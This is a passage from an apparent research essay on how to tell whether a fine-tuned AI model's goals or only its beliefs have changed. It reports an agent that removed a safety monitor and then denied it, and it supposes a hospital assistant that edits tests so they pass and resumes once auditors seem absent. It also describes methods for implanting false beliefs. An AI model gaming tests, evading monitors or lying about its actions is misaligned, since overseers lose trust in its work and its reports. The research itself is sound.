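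The Model Spec contains something very like an informed-desire theory, but applies it to the user. According to a passage quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the model should consider how a user might respond to relevant information, to consequences they had overlooked, or to a chance to think more deliberately. The model can point out that someone about to send an angry email might regret it on reflection, but predicting that the user would change their mind doesn't entitle the model to act as if they had. For Owen, the collector of fountain pens, this means that what he would want after reflection is a reason to help him reflect, but the decision about the next pen remains his to make as he is now. The passage doesn't address whether the model's own goals would survive the same reflection.

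### Telling a goal from a belief or a report

Asking the hospital's assistant about its goals is the simplest way to investigate them, but it gives the weakest evidence. Kaplan points out that the model's description of itself comes from the same parameters whose change is in question. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, mentions an OpenAI agent that removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so. Even reports that seem honest depend on how the question is worded. After Claude was trained on its constitution, it gave different answers when Kutasov and colleagues asked "what does Claude think" and "what do you think". They interpret the difference as a sign that the model had not fully identified with the character it was learning about. In Brandt's test, an apparent change in what "Claude" values might therefore be only a change in the model's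 information about Claude.

Across many versions of the model in that experiment, those that recalled the constitution better also did better on open questions about values and blackmailed less, so the model hadn't merely memorised the text. But the correlation doesn't show that recalling the constitution caused the better conduct, since more training could have produced both.

To establish that a model believes a claim, researchers look for the claim's effects on distantly related tasks, challenge the model about it, and examine the model's internal activity. These tests can give conflicting results. The model that Slocum and colleagues trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, yet could identify the same law as an error when asked to criticise a text. The internal evidence was also inconclusive. Ordinary probes, simple classifiers that sort a model's activity into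 "true" and "false", mostly classified the implanted facts as true. A stricter kind could still distinguish most of them from genuine knowledge, but the researchers note that it might have been detecting traces of the training rather than disbelief.

A newer method tries to make a model believe a fact in its prompt as deeply as one it learned through fine-tuning. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false facts, with each document's fact in a marked slot at the start. When they then put a new fact in the slot, the model often treated it as something it had always known. They counted a response as a success only if the model acted on the fact without naming the prompt as its source. The success rate on simple questions was 9% before training, 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after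 training on 10,000.

If this worked well enough, the hospital could change the facts from one conversation to the next and the model would still register them, but it doesn't yet work that well. When a user pushed back and cited authorities, the model gave up facts from the slot more readily than facts from ordinary fine-tuning. Sutradhar and Roger also used reinforcement learning to stop the model from mentioning the slot, which raised the success rate on some measures. They warn that those measures became harder to trust because this training rewarded the model for looking as if it believed the facts. They therefore also used a tool that translates the model's internal activity into words, and counted how often it produced words such as "false" and "wrong". It produced them often when the original model dealt with a false fact, but hardly ever when the trained model did.

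If a developer trains an assistant until it passes Brandt's test, passing is no longer good evidence that the assistant's goals respond to facts, because it may only have learned to act as if they do.

Values and beliefs are particularly hard to separate in political views. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* describes models trained on liberal or conservative conversations. The training shifted their answers most on direct political questions and less on less directly political ones, but it also affected their performance on a task that measures gender bias. An effect on a task is better evidence of a lasting tendency than a stated opinion is, but it still doesn't show whether the model now favours a different outcome or has different beliefs about men and women.

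Separating a goal from a belief about means requires holding the belief fixed and seeing what the system does. Suppose the hospital fine-tunes its assistant on documents showing that auditors catch nearly every edited test, and the assistant stops editing. The hospital then convinces the assistant that the auditors are away for Christmas. If the assistant starts editing again, it had learned about the auditors but kept its goal.

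The hospital could get closer to Brandt's own question by using documents that give only true facts about what happens when appointments software breaks, such as which clinics lost their lists, how long patients waited, and how often an edited test had hidden the fault. The documents wouldn't mention AI systems or praise or blame anyone. One copy of the assistant would train on these documents. A second would train on equally long documents about hospital catering, to show the effects of fine-tuning in general. A third would train on documents that use the same vocabulary as the first set but make the invented claim that edited tests do no harm. To check that the first copy had absorbed the facts, the hospital would look at its unrelated work, such as whether it now schedules risky updates for the middle of the night. The hospital would then count each copy's edited tests with reasoning on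 and off, and count them again after the next round of routine training.

The experiment would also have to count the tests the assistant edits in a practice program that no patient will ever use. If the assistant trained on the true facts edited fewer tests in the real software but as many as ever in the practice program, the facts would have given it a reason to hold back where patients could suffer, but its interest in passing tests would be unchanged. Similarly, a gambler who bets less but plays a free machine as eagerly as before still has the same desire to gamble.
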